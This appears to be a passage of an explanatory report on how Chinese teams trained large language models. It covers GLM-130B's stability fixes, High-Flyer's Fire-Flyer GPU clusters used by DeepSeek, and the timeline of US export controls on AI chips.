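Even on Nvidia hardware, the team had to tune the code. It found that A100s multiply near-square matrices fastest, and chose sequences of 2,048 tokens partly for that reason. The run reached 43.3% of the GPUs' peak speed counting recomputed operations, or 32.5% without them. At that speed, training on 400 billion tokens takes about 46 days. The run lasted 58 days, so about a fifth of the time went on other things, probably mostly hardware failures, of which Zeng and colleagues reported many.

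GLM-130B scored 44.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. On LAMBADA, with no examples in the prompt, it scored 80.2% to GPT-3's 76.2%. Much of the LAMBADA lead came from processing the whole passage at once. When the team restricted GLM-130B to processing text from left to right, like GPT-3, the two models scored about the same. GLM-130B's MMLU scores were still rising when the 60 days ended.

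### Keeping the run stable

Before the final run, the team had more than 30 failed trials with models of around 100 billion parameters. Typically, the training error shot up, and sometimes it never came down. This happened partly because some values grew too large for 16-bit numbers. The team's laboratory had met this problem with CogView, a 4-billion-parameter model, but the remedies used then were not enough for 130 billion parameters.

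The first of three decisive changes was DeepNorm, a way to combine each layer's input with its output. An ordinary network simply adds the two, whereas DeepNorm multiplies the input by √(2N), where N is the number of layers, before adding the output and normalising the sum. For 70 layers, the factor is about 12. DeepNorm also shrinks some of the layer's starting weights by the same factor, which limits how much any single layer can change the result early in training.

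Training still failed with DeepNorm because the attention scores, which measure how relevant each token is to another, could exceed the 16-bit limit. The team switched to 32 bits for the softmax, which converts these scores into proportions, and left most other arithmetic in 16 bits. After this change, the model trained successfully.

The last change dealt with the embedding layer, the table that converts each token into 12,288 numbers. Early in training its gradients were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. Zeng and colleagues noticed that when gradients spiked, training usually collapsed a few steps later. They replaced each embedding *e* with

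0.1 × *e* + 0.9 × (a copy of *e* that training treats as fixed).

The two parts add up to *e*, so the model's predictions stay the same. But gradients flow only through the first part, so they shrink to a tenth. This removed most of the spikes with almost no loss of speed. The final run still diverged three times in its later stages, and the team recovered by shrinking these gradients further.

Besides its numerical mistakes, the team used the wrong collection of worked tasks with instructions for the first 23,000 steps, about half the run. These tasks made up a small part of the training text. The team kept a log of every restart, and OpenI, a Chinese code-sharing platform, hosts a copy.

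The A100 supports BF16, another 16-bit format, which would have been an easier solution to the 16-bit problem because it covers a far wider range of numbers, though with less precision. The developers of BLOOM, an open model of similar size from an international research project, used it. The GLM team decided against it because they found that it took about 15% more memory, and older GPUs such as the V100 do not support it. They wanted a model that would run on many kinds of hardware, so they spent months working on stability instead.

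### Inspur's Yuan 1.0

Inspur, a Chinese server maker, trained a larger dense model in 2021. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which had 245 billion parameters and ran on 2,128 GPUs, almost certainly Nvidia's. It was trained on 180 billion tokens, four and a half times as many as were used for PanGu-α's largest model. Inspur had 5 TB of Chinese text, enough to train the model without repeating any.

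The team chose the shape of the model to suit the cluster. When several GPUs share a layer, the ratio of computing time to communication time is proportional to

*h* + *S*/6,

where *h* is how many numbers represent each token and *S* is the length of a sequence. Wide layers and long sequences therefore keep GPUs busy, while extra layers make the pipeline longer. For the 245-billion-parameter model this sum is about 16,700, three times as much as for the 13-billion-parameter version. The team also kept each step below 10 million tokens, because larger steps could make training unstable. The GLM team's batches of 12,000 sequences would have been well over that limit.

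| | Yuan 1.0 | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 245 billion | 130 billion |
| GPUs | 2,128 | 768 |
| GPUs sharing each layer | 8 | 4 |
| Pipeline stages | 38 | 8 |
| Copies of the model | 7 | 24 |
| Sequences per copy in each step | 480 | 176 |
| Pipeline idle time, relative to useful time | 8% | 4% |
| Training tokens | 180 billion | 400 billion |
| Share of peak speed | 45% | 43% |

Yuan's 45% utilisation probably includes recomputed operations, since Wu and colleagues' formulas count them. If so, it is directly comparable with GLM-130B's 43% and with the 45% that Nvidia's engineers reached on a model of GPT-3's size. Two Chinese teams came close to the best published results, using methods that were already public. PanGu-α's developers never published their utilisation on Ascend, and BaGuaLu reached about 19% on the Sunway with a different type of model.

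### Alibaba's M6-10T

Alibaba trained its M6 models on pictures and text. In 2021 the company announced M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts version with 10 trillion parameters, and reported training it on 512 GPUs in 10 days. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a model that size takes 160 TB of memory, but 512 GPUs with 32 GB each would have only about 16 TB in total.

Alibaba got around this by training in two stages. In the first, all the layers shared one set of parameters. A 50-layer model, for example, then has to store only a fiftieth of its parameters, so it needs much less memory and communication. In the second, each layer received its own copy of the shared parameters, and the copies were trained separately so they could diverge. The full-sized model therefore did not have to learn everything from scratch.

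The full model still did not fit on the GPUs, so the software kept some layers in the servers' ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper, and copied their parameters to the GPUs when needed. This copying is slow, so the software limited the GPUs' waiting time by moving no more layers than necessary.

M6-10T had 77 times as many parameters as GLM-130B but used about a ninth as many GPU-days. Fitting such a large model into a small cluster was impressive, but ten days on 512 GPUs is a short training run for a model of any size. Other Chinese teams had doubts about sparse models in general. GPT-3's main attraction was that it could do new tasks without further training, and Wu and colleagues knew of no mixture-of-experts model that had been tested this way. Baidu's researchers also chose a dense model, because they knew of no sparse one that had performed better.

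### Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan

*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presented a dense Chinese model with 260 billion parameters, which Baidu developed with Peng Cheng Laboratory. The paper's authors include the laboratory's director, Wen Gao, and Wei Zeng, the first author of the PanGu-α paper. The project used Baidu's Nvidia V100 GPUs and the laboratory's Huawei Ascend 910s.

Baidu could switch between chips more easily than most because it had its own framework, PaddlePaddle. The software represents the model as a graph of operations and, separately, the machine as a list of processors with their speeds, memory and connections. A planner uses both to decide how to split the work. Moving from V100s to Ascends changes the machine description and the plan, but the model's code can mostly stay the same. Engineers still have to write a fast version of each operation for each chip.

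ERNIE needed more of these operations than a GPT-style model. It has one large network for general features and two smaller ones on top, one for understanding text and one for generating it. It also learned from a knowledge graph, learned to distinguish real text from text generated by an earlier ERNIE model, and was distilled into several smaller models during training. A company with its own framework and a partner that ran a large Ascend cluster could support all this on two kinds of chip, which a university group could not easily have done.

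ERNIE 3.0 Titan's larger size did not clearly make it a better model. GLM-130B, with half as many parameters, scored higher on all 12 Chinese tasks that the GLM team tried, although GLM's fill-in-the-blank training may partly explain the gap on two reading tests.

### How much each reason mattered

The GLM-130B team probably trained on Nvidia GPUs because they were available. The team spent four months looking for a machine and used the first large one that somebody offered for long enough. Zhipu, a start-up, could offer A100s because they were on sale in China. At the prices High-Flyer reported, 768 A100s in Nvidia's standard servers would have cost around 150 million yuan. If a sponsor had offered as many Ascends for two months, the team might have used those instead.

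Nvidia's software advantage was large but easy to exaggerate, since the GLM team still spent weeks debugging Megatron and DeepSpeed and tuning operators for the A100. The advantage came largely from the number of other teams doing similar work. The teams behind BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B were training models of this size on A100s at about the same time, saw the same sudden jumps in training error and published what they tried, so the GLM team could compare its failures with theirs. On a Sunway machine, it would have had to work out alone whether a failure came from the model, the new operators or the chip.

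This also explains why porting was a burden. It mainly took up the time of a few people who understood both the model and the hardware, and the GLM team needed them while it was still trying to make the model stable. Porting to three Chinese platforms took only about two months, and it depended on engineers from the machines' owners.

Numerical stability was a weaker reason. Many of the GLM team's worst failures came from the model's design or the team's own mistakes, and some continued after the move to A100s. The A100's clearest advantage for stability was BF16, which the team did not use.

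### The case for domestic hardware

Huawei and the national laboratories also had a reasonable case for training on Ascend chips. PanGu-α had shown by April 2021 that Ascends could train a dense model larger than GPT-3. Peng Cheng Laboratory's cluster had more than four times the peak speed of the 96 servers that Zhipu lent for GLM-130B. It could have done all of that model's arithmetic in the same 58 days at about 6% of its peak speed. Even poor software might have been enough to reach that speed if the laboratory had been willing to give one project the whole machine.

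Security was another argument for domestic chips. American rules had already restricted Huawei and Sunway, and a Chinese laboratory that depended on Nvidia could lose its supplier in the same way. But that was a future risk, and a team with a model to train in 2022 had little reason to do the porting work for everyone else. Huawei and the state laboratories did have a reason, so they did most of the early work on Ascend.

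The strongest evidence for their side came from Tang's own group, which trained CodeGeeX, a 13-billion-parameter model that writes computer code, on more than 1,000 Ascend 910s. Tang (2023) reported in *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* that the team rewrote several operators and used an automatic search to find faster ways to multiply matrices. These changes improved performance on the Ascends by 257%, which means the original software had been wasting well over half of the speed the chips could deliver. The group had expert help from Teng Su, who co-wrote both the PanGu-α and CodeGeeX papers. CodeGeeX is also a tenth of GLM-130B's size and much easier to split across chips. Still, the same people who had trained on A100s could evidently use Ascends productively when they had the machines and the time.

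The GLM-130B project was still short of computing power. In August 2022, Tsinghua KEG wrote that a model of that size should ideally be trained on about 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as GLM-130B had been, and asked for sponsors and computing platforms to continue the work. Training on 4 trillion tokens would have taken more than a year and a half on the project's 768 A100s. At the same speed per GPU, High-Flyer's second cluster, with about 10,000 A100s, could have done it in under two months.

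## How did High-Flyer build the Fire-Flyer clusters that DeepSeek used?

The hedge fund High-Flyer built two GPU clusters for its own research, Fire-Flyer 1 with about 1,100 GPUs and Fire-Flyer 2 with about 10,000 A100s. It roughly halved the cost of Fire-Flyer 2 by using ordinary servers, in which the connections between GPUs are much slower than in Nvidia's own servers, and its engineers wrote software to make up some of the difference. In 2023 High-Flyer founded DeepSeek, which used Fire-Flyer 2 for its early language models. Most of the technical detail comes from An and colleagues, who worked for DeepSeek, so it is not an independent assessment.

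### From share trading to Fire-Flyer 1

On 21 October 2016 High-Flyer took its first live trading position chosen by a deep-learning model, according to High-Flyer's own timeline. By the end of 2017 it used AI in almost all its strategies, and its models were outgrowing single machines. It set up a research company, High-Flyer AI, whose engineers built Fire-Flyer 1 with 500 GPUs and later expanded it to 1,100. High-Flyer retired the cluster after 18 months. The timeline gives no years for the cluster, but *High-Flyer*, an online encyclopedia article, dates it to 2020 and its retirement to 2021.

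Liang Wenfeng, the founder, told Yu that High-Flyer expanded gradually, from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. High-Flyer kept its machines in a commercial data centre until it had a few hundred GPUs, then built its own server room.

Baptista reported that both clusters consisted entirely of A100s. This is probably wrong for Fire-Flyer 1, because Nvidia launched the A100 only in 2020 and Yu dated High-Flyer's first A100s to 2021. The timeline mentions only "GPUs" and "accelerator cards", so the GPU model is unknown.

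Accounts also differ on what the clusters were for. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* describes them as machines for analysing financial data. Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few GPUs and that curiosity about AI was the main reason for buying more. He seems to understate how much computing power trading needed, since the timeline gives a shortage of it for High-Flyer's models as the reason for building a cluster.

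### Fire-Flyer 2 before DeepSeek

High-Flyer spent 1 billion yuan on Fire-Flyer 2. *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from the University of Virginia's NSDPI, dates the purchase of the cluster's 10,000 A100s to 2020. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* gives 2021, and according to Ma's *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (2025), Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips that year. An and colleagues, who ran the cluster, also date its construction to 2021, so the later date is more credible.

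Fire-Flyer 2 may not have had all 10,000 GPUs running in 2021. High-Flyer's timeline lists an expansion that doubled the cluster's capacity in the same entry as a charitable donation that Caproasia, a financial news site, dates to 2022. High-Flyer counted 56.74 million GPU-hours in 2022, with average occupancy of at least 96%. At 96% occupancy, 10,000 GPUs would have worked about 84 million hours, so an average of about 6,700 were in service. The cluster probably started with about 5,000 GPUs and reached 10,000 during 2022, though High-Flyer could have bought them all earlier.

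The cluster ran 1.35 million tasks in the year, at an average of 42 GPU-hours each, or about five hours on one eight-GPU server. Training GLM-130B took slightly over a million GPU-hours, so the cluster's total for the year could have covered about fifty runs of that length. High-Flyer mostly used the cluster for many small experiments, whatever their subject.

Some of the work run on the cluster came from outside researchers, whom High-Flyer invited to apply for accounts and connect remotely (*开始使用 hfai*, 2022). The timeline counts 27% of the year's GPU-hours as spare capacity that went to research support. It does not break down the other 73% between trading and High-Flyer's own AI research.

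### Ordinary servers instead of Nvidia's

Nvidia sold the A100 in two forms. The SXM version sits on a special board that joins all the GPUs through a fast connection called NVLink. Nvidia's own server, the DGX A100, has eight SXM GPUs. The PCIe version is a card that fits the expansion slots of ordinary servers. High-Flyer chose PCIe cards and also used far fewer network cards than Nvidia did.

| | Fire-Flyer 2 server | DGX A100 |
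|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 PCIe A100s, 40 GB each | 8 SXM A100s, 40 GB each |
| Connection between GPUs | PCIe, with NVLink between pairs added later | NVLink among all eight, 600 GB/s |
| Network cards | one, 200 gigabits/s | nine, 200 gigabits/s each |
| CPU cores | 64 | 128 |
| Main memory | 512 GB | 2,048 GB |
| Relative price | 60 | 100 |

The server's single network card carries 25 GB/s, which leaves about 3 GB/s for each of the eight GPUs. In a DGX, each GPU can have its own network card. The connections inside the server are also slow. A PCIe A100 can send about 27 GB/s to the CPU, less than a tenth of what NVLink carries in each direction.

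High-Flyer accepted these limits because most popular models in 2021 were small. An and colleagues list the language model BERT and image models such as ResNet, all with under a billion parameters. A model of that size fits on one GPU, so data parallelism is enough and the GPUs only need to exchange gradients.

This complicates Liang's later statement that GPT-3 had already made the direction of AI clear. In 2021, a buyer intent on training a model like GPT-3 would have had good reason to pay for NVLink. But High-Flyer's engineers left room to add it between pairs of cards, so they had at least considered larger models.

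### Two zones joined by a few links

The network is split into two zones, each a two-layer fat tree, a layout that gives every server a full-speed path to every other. High-Flyer used 40-port switches. In each zone, 40 "leaf" switches each use 20 ports to connect to servers, making 800 connections. Each leaf's other 20 ports connect to 20 "spine" switches, one port to each. A message goes from a server to its leaf, up to a spine and down to the destination's leaf.

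With eight GPUs in a server, 10,000 GPUs need about 1,250 servers, too many for one zone. High-Flyer built two zones with about 600 GPU servers each and joined them with only a few links, rather than adding the usual third layer of switches. The nearly 200 storage servers each have two network cards, one connected to each zone, so every GPU can read the same data without using the links between zones.

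The few links between the zones suffice because the scheduler lets at most one job span both zones at a time, and the programs that sum gradients arrange the servers so that only one pair communicates between zones. This works well for data parallelism, because the gradients from a whole zone can be summed first and sent across as a single set. It would work badly for an MoE model with experts in both zones, because tokens would have to cross at every MoE layer.

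### Half the price, with a catch

An and colleagues compared the price of their cluster with that of a DGX cluster with the same number of GPUs. The figures are relative prices. The middle column is for High-Flyer's servers on an ordinary three-layer network.

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | Same servers, three-layer network | DGX cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 122 | 200 | 1,320 |
| Network price | 350 | 600 | 4,000 |
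| Server price | 11,250 | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Total | 11,600 | 11,850 | 23,000 |

About two-thirds of the saving came from the servers and a third from the network. The two-zone layout saved only about 2% of the total price. The network was cheap because it connected one network card per server instead of eight or nine, which also made it much slower.

An and colleagues timed matrix multiplication in 16-bit arithmetic. Each PCIe card reached 220 teraFLOPS, about 83% of the 263 reached by the SXM version. They summarized this as about 80% of the performance at half the cost. But the test runs on a single GPU, so it doesn't measure communication between GPUs, the main weakness of the cheaper design. They did not publish a test in which both kinds of cluster trained the same language model. The comparison is probably fair for the small models High-Flyer had in mind, but it overstates the cheaper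 design's relative performance on large ones.

The energy comparison used a small but real training job. While training ResNet, High-Flyer's servers drew 2,500 watts, 40% less than the DGX's 4,200. Because a slower server has to run for longer, the energy saving for the same work is about 28% if High-Flyer's servers train at 83% of the DGX's speed.

The whole cluster used just over 3 megawatts. Liang said electricity and maintenance together cost about 1% of the hardware price per year, which would be 10 million yuan for Fire-Flyer 2. That would cover the electricity only if it cost no more than about 0.38 yuan per kilowatt-hour, with nothing left for maintenance, so the true share was probably higher.

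### Adding gradients on the CPU

Most teams use NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, for the all-reduce of the gradients. On Fire-Flyer 2 it was slow. High-Flyer's engineers wrote a replacement called HFReduce, which does the adding on the servers' CPUs:

1. As the backward pass produces gradients, each GPU copies them to the server's main memory in chunks.
2. When a chunk has arrived from all eight GPUs, the CPU adds the eight versions together. The server now holds one set of sums instead of eight sets of gradients.
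3. The servers combine their sums over the network. They form a tree, in which each server adds its own numbers to those it receives and passes the result towards the root. The root then sends the total back down. HFReduce runs two such trees at once, each with half the data, so that a server at the edge of one tree can do its share of forwarding in the other.
4. The CPU copies the total back to all eight GPUs.

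These steps overlap, so one chunk can cross the network while the CPU adds up the next. The GPUs can also continue the backward pass for earlier layers.

HFReduce moves less data through the PCIe slots than NCCL does. NCCL's ring all-reduce makes each GPU send and receive nearly twice the size of the gradients. With HFReduce, a GPU sends its gradients once and receives the total once.

The CPUs also slowed NCCL. High-Flyer's engineers consulted AMD and Nvidia and found that AMD's Rome processors lack a feature that speeds up direct transfers between a GPU and a network card. These transfers reach only 9 to 10 GB/s, although the card can carry 25 GB/s. The ring's double traffic halves the effective transfer rate to just under 5 GB/s, almost exactly the best speed NCCL achieved. HFReduce avoids the problem because its data goes to the network card from main memory.

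HFReduce also leaves the GPU's arithmetic units free. NCCL slows training by using some of them for its additions, while HFReduce uses separate circuits in the GPU that only copy data.

An and colleagues measured both programs on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, using 186 MiB of data. The right-hand column is calculated from those speeds for a billion-parameter model, which has 2 GB of 16-bit gradients.

| | Measured bandwidth | Time to sum 2 GB of gradients |
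|---|---|---|
| NCCL | 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s | 0.4 to 1.3 seconds |
| HFReduce | 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s | 0.25 to 0.3 seconds |
| HFReduce with NVLink between pairs | over 10 GB/s | under 0.2 seconds |

The speed of main memory limits HFReduce. Each unit of gradients requires 24 memory reads or writes: eight to receive the GPUs' copies, nine for the CPU to add them, five for the network exchange and two to return the result. Memory handles about 320 GB/s in practice, so HFReduce can process at most 13.3 GB/s of gradients. The measured speed was lower, mainly because two of the eight GPUs share one port into the CPU. Each could send 27 GB/s alone, but together they can send only about 37 GB/s.

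In a full training test on VGG16, an old image classifier, High-Flyer's software with HFReduce took half as long as PyTorch with NCCL. VGG16 has large gradients, so the test favoured a faster all-reduce. Scaling from 32 to 512 GPUs kept 88% of the speed per GPU. The result is convincing for Fire-Flyer 2, but HFReduce loses most of its advantages on a DGX, where NCCL can use NVLink and eight network cards.

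### Adapting the cluster to language models

To save money and avoid faults, High-Flyer at first left out NVLink bridges, connectors that join two neighbouring PCIe cards at 600 GB/s. It added them when demand for language models grew, because these models needed more than a fast all-reduce.

The bridges sped up HFReduce because each pair of GPUs could add its gradients before sending the sum to the CPU, so main memory received four sets of gradients instead of eight. The bridges also made tensor parallelism practical, but only across two GPUs, while a DGX can split a layer across eight.

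That difference matters for a model like DeepSeek's first large one, which had 67 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, it needs at least 27 GPUs with 40 GB each. Splitting each layer across eight GPUs would require four pipeline stages, while splitting it across two would require 14 and leave the GPUs idle for longer. ZeRO would shorten both pipelines but still leave Fire-Flyer 2 at a disadvantage.

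*haiscale* (小杞, 2022) introduced High-Flyer's training library, HaiScale, in December 2022. The library combined tools for data parallelism, pipeline parallelism and moving intermediate results to main memory. It also had its own version of fully sharded data parallelism, which is based on ZeRO. In An and colleagues' test, this version cut training time by nearly half compared with PyTorch's.

The post recommends training models the size of GPT-3 with a pipeline method in which each GPU holds several short runs of layers instead of one long one. So High-Flyer's engineers were preparing for such models months before DeepSeek existed, although they published speeds only for GPT-2 Medium, which is about 500 times smaller.

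In pipeline parallelism, the eight GPUs in a server compete for its single network card if they all finish their part at the same moment. HaiScale assigns these GPUs to different copies of the model and staggers when they send their results.

An and colleagues tested two language models with a fixed amount of text per step, so perfect scaling would halve the time per step whenever the number of GPUs doubled. The last column compares each run's speed per GPU with that of the smallest run.

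| Model | GPUs | Seconds per step | Speed per GPU kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (dense) | 64 | 64.1 | |
| | 512 | 9.7 | 82% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B (mixture of experts) | 40 | 79.6 | |
| | 320 | 10.7 | 93% |
| | 640 | 6.5 | 76% |

"Fire-Flyer AI-HPC" reports a parallel efficiency of 91% for LLaMA-13B, but its step times work out at 82%. The absolute speed is still very good. Each step covered 8.4 million tokens, so the 512 GPUs sustained about 131 teraFLOPS each, a utilisation of 42% without counting any recomputation. GLM-130B reached 32.5% on the same measure, though it is ten times larger and much harder to split across GPUs. The Fire-Flyer cluster could train a medium-sized language model efficiently, even though its designers had not planned for language models.

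Scaling the MoE model beyond 320 GPUs was less successful, partly because of the test itself. The model has ten pipeline stages, and with more copies of the model, each copy gets fewer sequences to work on. If every copy occupied ten GPUs and took one sequence at a time, the pipeline's idle time would rise from 6% to 12.5% of useful time. That accounts for only about a third of the lost speed, and contention for the network card may explain much of the rest. An and colleagues planned to give each GPU its own network card in the next design, which they intended for MoE models.

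### Storage and scheduling

The same network carried gradients and training data, so a burst of file reads could hold up an all-reduce. High-Flyer's engineers separated the traffic into different queues and spread the storage servers evenly across the switches. They also turned off the network's standard congestion control because they could not find settings that suited both HFReduce and file reads.

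The clusters' file system, 3FS, helps prevent network congestion by limiting how many storage servers can send data to one machine at once. A storage server reads the requested data from its disks, then requests permission from the receiving machine to send it. This delays each read slightly but keeps total throughput high. The system has 180 storage servers with 16 solid-state disks each, and its usable capacity is about 22 petabytes because it keeps two copies of all data. An and colleagues measured reads of 8 TB/s, close to the 9 TB/s that the network cards allow. DeepSeek released 3FS as open-source software on 28 February 2025, according to ChainCatcher's *DeepSeek open sources and releases 3FS, a high-speed parallel file system* (2025).

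Fast storage makes it quick to save a model during training. HaiScale's jobs normally save every five minutes, so a crash loses at most five minutes of work. Each server can write over 10 GB/s. At that speed, 64 servers could save the 32-bit weights and Adam averages of a 67-billion-parameter model, about 800 GB, in under two seconds. The GPUs first copy the data to main memory, so training continues while the servers write it to disk.

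Frequent saving also makes the cluster easy to share. High-Flyer's scheduler, HAI Platform, can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one. The interrupted program saves its state, signals that it is ready to stop, and later resumes from the same point. Users receive whole eight-GPU servers instead of single GPUs, which encourages them to write programs that use all eight.

An and colleagues wrote that this system makes 99% utilisation possible, meaning that 99% of the GPUs have a job to run. The figure doesn't measure how close those jobs come to the GPUs' peak speed.

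### What went wrong with the hardware

The cluster's GPUs reported 12,970 errors in a year, mostly between 2023 and 2024.

| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mainly programs using memory they should not | 7,114 | 55% |
| NVLink bridges | 5,521 | 43% |
| GPU memory faults that the hardware detected | 277 | 2% |
| Failures that needed a GPU reset or a reboot | 57 | 0.4% |
| Failure of a GPU's internal control processor | 1 | under 0.1% |

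The NVLink bridges produced about 15 errors a day. High-Flyer had worried about their reliability, and An and colleagues found no good way to prevent the errors except removing bridges that failed repeatedly. In another cluster they cite, NVLink caused 54 of 103 failures, so the problem was not limited to PCIe cards. Faulty memory may also have caused some of the errors in the software row.

Network links failed about 200 times in the year, at random across the cluster. One broken link can stop a job running on hundreds of GPUs.

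Errors that the hardware did not detect were harder to deal with. An and colleagues found that some GPUs miscalculated or corrupted their memory, which caused training error to rise sharply. The GLM-130B team had spent months on similar symptoms, most of which came from the model or the code. To catch faulty machines early, HAI Platform tests every server weekly. It checks each byte of GPU memory, runs large matrix multiplications and tests the links, then takes failing servers out of service.

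### DeepSeek and its first models

High-Flyer began hiring for a language-model team at the end of 2022, after ChatGPT became popular, and announced the project on 11 April 2023. In May it named the new company DeepSeek. Liang told Yu that the company would pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas, and would publish most of its results. High-Flyer lent it staff and money. Venture capitalists were reluctant to invest because they wanted products soon, but Liang thought the GPUs and engineers were half of what the company needed.

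An and colleagues wrote that Fire-Flyer 2 "supports the training tasks" of DeepSeek's models and cited papers on six of them, all from 2024:

- DeepSeek LLM, a general language model
- DeepSeekMath, for mathematics
- DeepSeek-VL, for images and text
- DeepSeek-V2, a large MoE model
- DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for programming
- DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, for formal proofs

An and colleagues also used DeepSeekMoE-16B in their speed tests. This ties the cluster to DeepSeek's early work but does not establish that it trained all six models from start to finish. Training involves many smaller experiments, and "supports" could refer to any of them. By 2024 DeepSeek was also using H800s, a newer Nvidia GPU for the Chinese market. An and colleagues did not say which hardware they used for each model's main training run, how many GPUs the run used or how long it took.

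### How many GPUs did DeepSeek have?

High-Flyer's cluster of about 10,000 A100s is well documented. Its engineers described the servers, the network and a year of faults in detail, and High-Flyer had the GPUs before the US stopped A100 sales to China. The total should not include Fire-Flyer 1's 1,100 GPUs, because High-Flyer retired that cluster and Liang said the company had sold old cards second-hand.

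Estimates of DeepSeek's total stock of GPUs are much less certain. After its models became famous in January 2025, an outside estimate of around 50,000 newer Nvidia GPUs circulated widely. Such totals can combine chips of very different speeds, or chips a company owns with chips it can only access. SemiAnalysis wrote that High-Flyer had continually increased its supply of GPUs, which is plausible for a company that had gone from one GPU to 10,000. NSDPI called press claims that DeepSeek had succeeded with poor or limited hardware "overblown". The A100s alone support that view, since few companies in China had as many in 2023, but they do not indicate how many newer GPUs DeepSeek later acquired.

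## What did US export controls restrict, and when did they take effect?

Until late August 2022, most Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best GPUs without restriction. Earlier US export controls applied to named organisations, including several supercomputing centres and Huawei. In August 2022 the US banned unlicensed sales of the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to anyone in China. In October 2023 it extended the ban to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules.

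| In force from | What the US restricted |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | Exports to a military university and three supercomputing centres |
| May 2019 | Exports to Huawei |
| June 2019 | Exports to five more supercomputing organisations |
| May 2020 | Foreign-made chips of Huawei's own design, if US technology helped to make them |
| 17 August 2020 | Other foreign-made chips for Huawei, if US technology helped to make them |
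| 8 April 2021 | Exports to seven more supercomputing organisations, three of them linked to Sunway |
| 26 August 2022 | A100 and H100 sales to China |
| 21 October 2022 | All chips above set limits on both speed and links, and parts for Chinese supercomputers |
| 23 October 2023 | A800 and H800 sales to China |
| 17 November 2023 | The rest of a wider rule based on speed alone |

### The supercomputing centres

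The Entity List names organisations that exporters may supply only under licence. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which publishes the list, dates its first supercomputer entries to February 2015. These were China's National University of Defense Technology and the supercomputer centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors in its Tianhe machines, and the bureau believed the machines were used for work on nuclear explosives.

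Five more organisations followed in June 2019 because of their work on exascale computers and their military ties. They included Hygon, whose accelerators the GLM-130B team later tried, and the Jiangnan institute in Wuxi, which helped develop the Sunway machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added another seven entities. They included the Wuxi supercomputing centre, Sunway Microelectronics and a chip design centre in Shanghai. The bureau would review licence applications with a presumption of denial, but exporters could complete shipments already in transit on 8 April.

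The listing came too late to stop the new Sunway machine, which ran on Chinese processors and had reportedly passed one exaFLOPS a month earlier. A listing also mainly affected American goods. A memory chip from South Korea, for example, could fall outside it even if the factory used American equipment. In October 2022 the bureau acknowledged that many supercomputer parts based on US technology came from other countries. It extended the licence requirement to many of these parts for 28 organisations already on the list, including the Wuxi centre and both Sunway chip designers.

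### How Huawei lost TSMC

The United States added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Huawei could no longer freely buy American components, but TSMC could still make Huawei's Ascend processors because chips made in Taiwan did not normally count as American exports.

In May 2020, the US introduced a rule requiring a licence for foreign-made goods that Huawei had designed or produced and that were the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2020). The rule covered the chips TSMC made for Huawei because TSMC relied on American equipment. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei on 15 May and planned to ship it no wafers after 14 September (Frumusanu, 2020, *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*).

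Until 17 August 2020, Huawei could still have bought chips that another company had designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) then required suppliers to get a licence whenever a listed Huawei company was the buyer, an intermediary or the final user, whoever had designed the chip. The rule also added 38 more affiliates to the list, including Huawei's cloud computing businesses in several Chinese cities.

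Converge Digest noted in *Huawei expects production of its Kirin 5G silicon to end by Sept 15* (2020) that the rules would also stop production of Huawei's AI chips. But Huawei had four months between the last orders and the last shipments. Frumusanu mentioned widespread speculation that it had placed very large orders in advance.

AI processors are much easier to stockpile than phone chips. The main die of an Ascend 910 measures about 456 square millimetres, so a standard wafer holds roughly 120 dies. Even if half the dies were faulty, the 4,096 processors in Peng Cheng Laboratory's cluster would need fewer than 70 wafers. A phone maker that sells tens of millions of handsets a year needs thousands of wafers.

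TSMC's chips may have kept reaching Huawei after 2020. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor in Huawei's latest AI chip, and that TSMC cut off a customer it suspected of passing chips to Huawei. Huawei said it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect.

### The letters of August 2022

On 26 August 2022, the bureau told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the A100 and H100 to China, "effective immediately", according to the company's statement in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. This was the first restriction on Nvidia's sales to China as a whole. The bureau can impose such a requirement on a single company without first publishing a rule. The requirement might affect about $400 million of sales that Nvidia had expected that quarter. AMD, its main American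 rival in GPUs, received a similar notice.

The US allowed some exceptions for Nvidia's business outside China. TechTarget reported that the company could continue exports needed to develop the H100 until March 2023. It could also fill orders from Hong Kong for customers outside China until September 2023.

The letter also covered future Nvidia chips that roughly matched the A100 in both peak speed and the speed of their links to other chips, according to Converge Digest. The requirement would therefore not apply to a chip as fast as the A100 but with slower links, which gave Nvidia an early indication of what it could still sell.

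### The chip test of October 2022

The bureau announced its general rules on 7 October 2022. The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect that day, the limits on Americans helping Chinese chip factories on 12 October, and the chip test on 21 October.

The test had two parts, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both:

speed in trillions of operations a second × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

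and

total link speed to other chips ≥ 600 GB/s.

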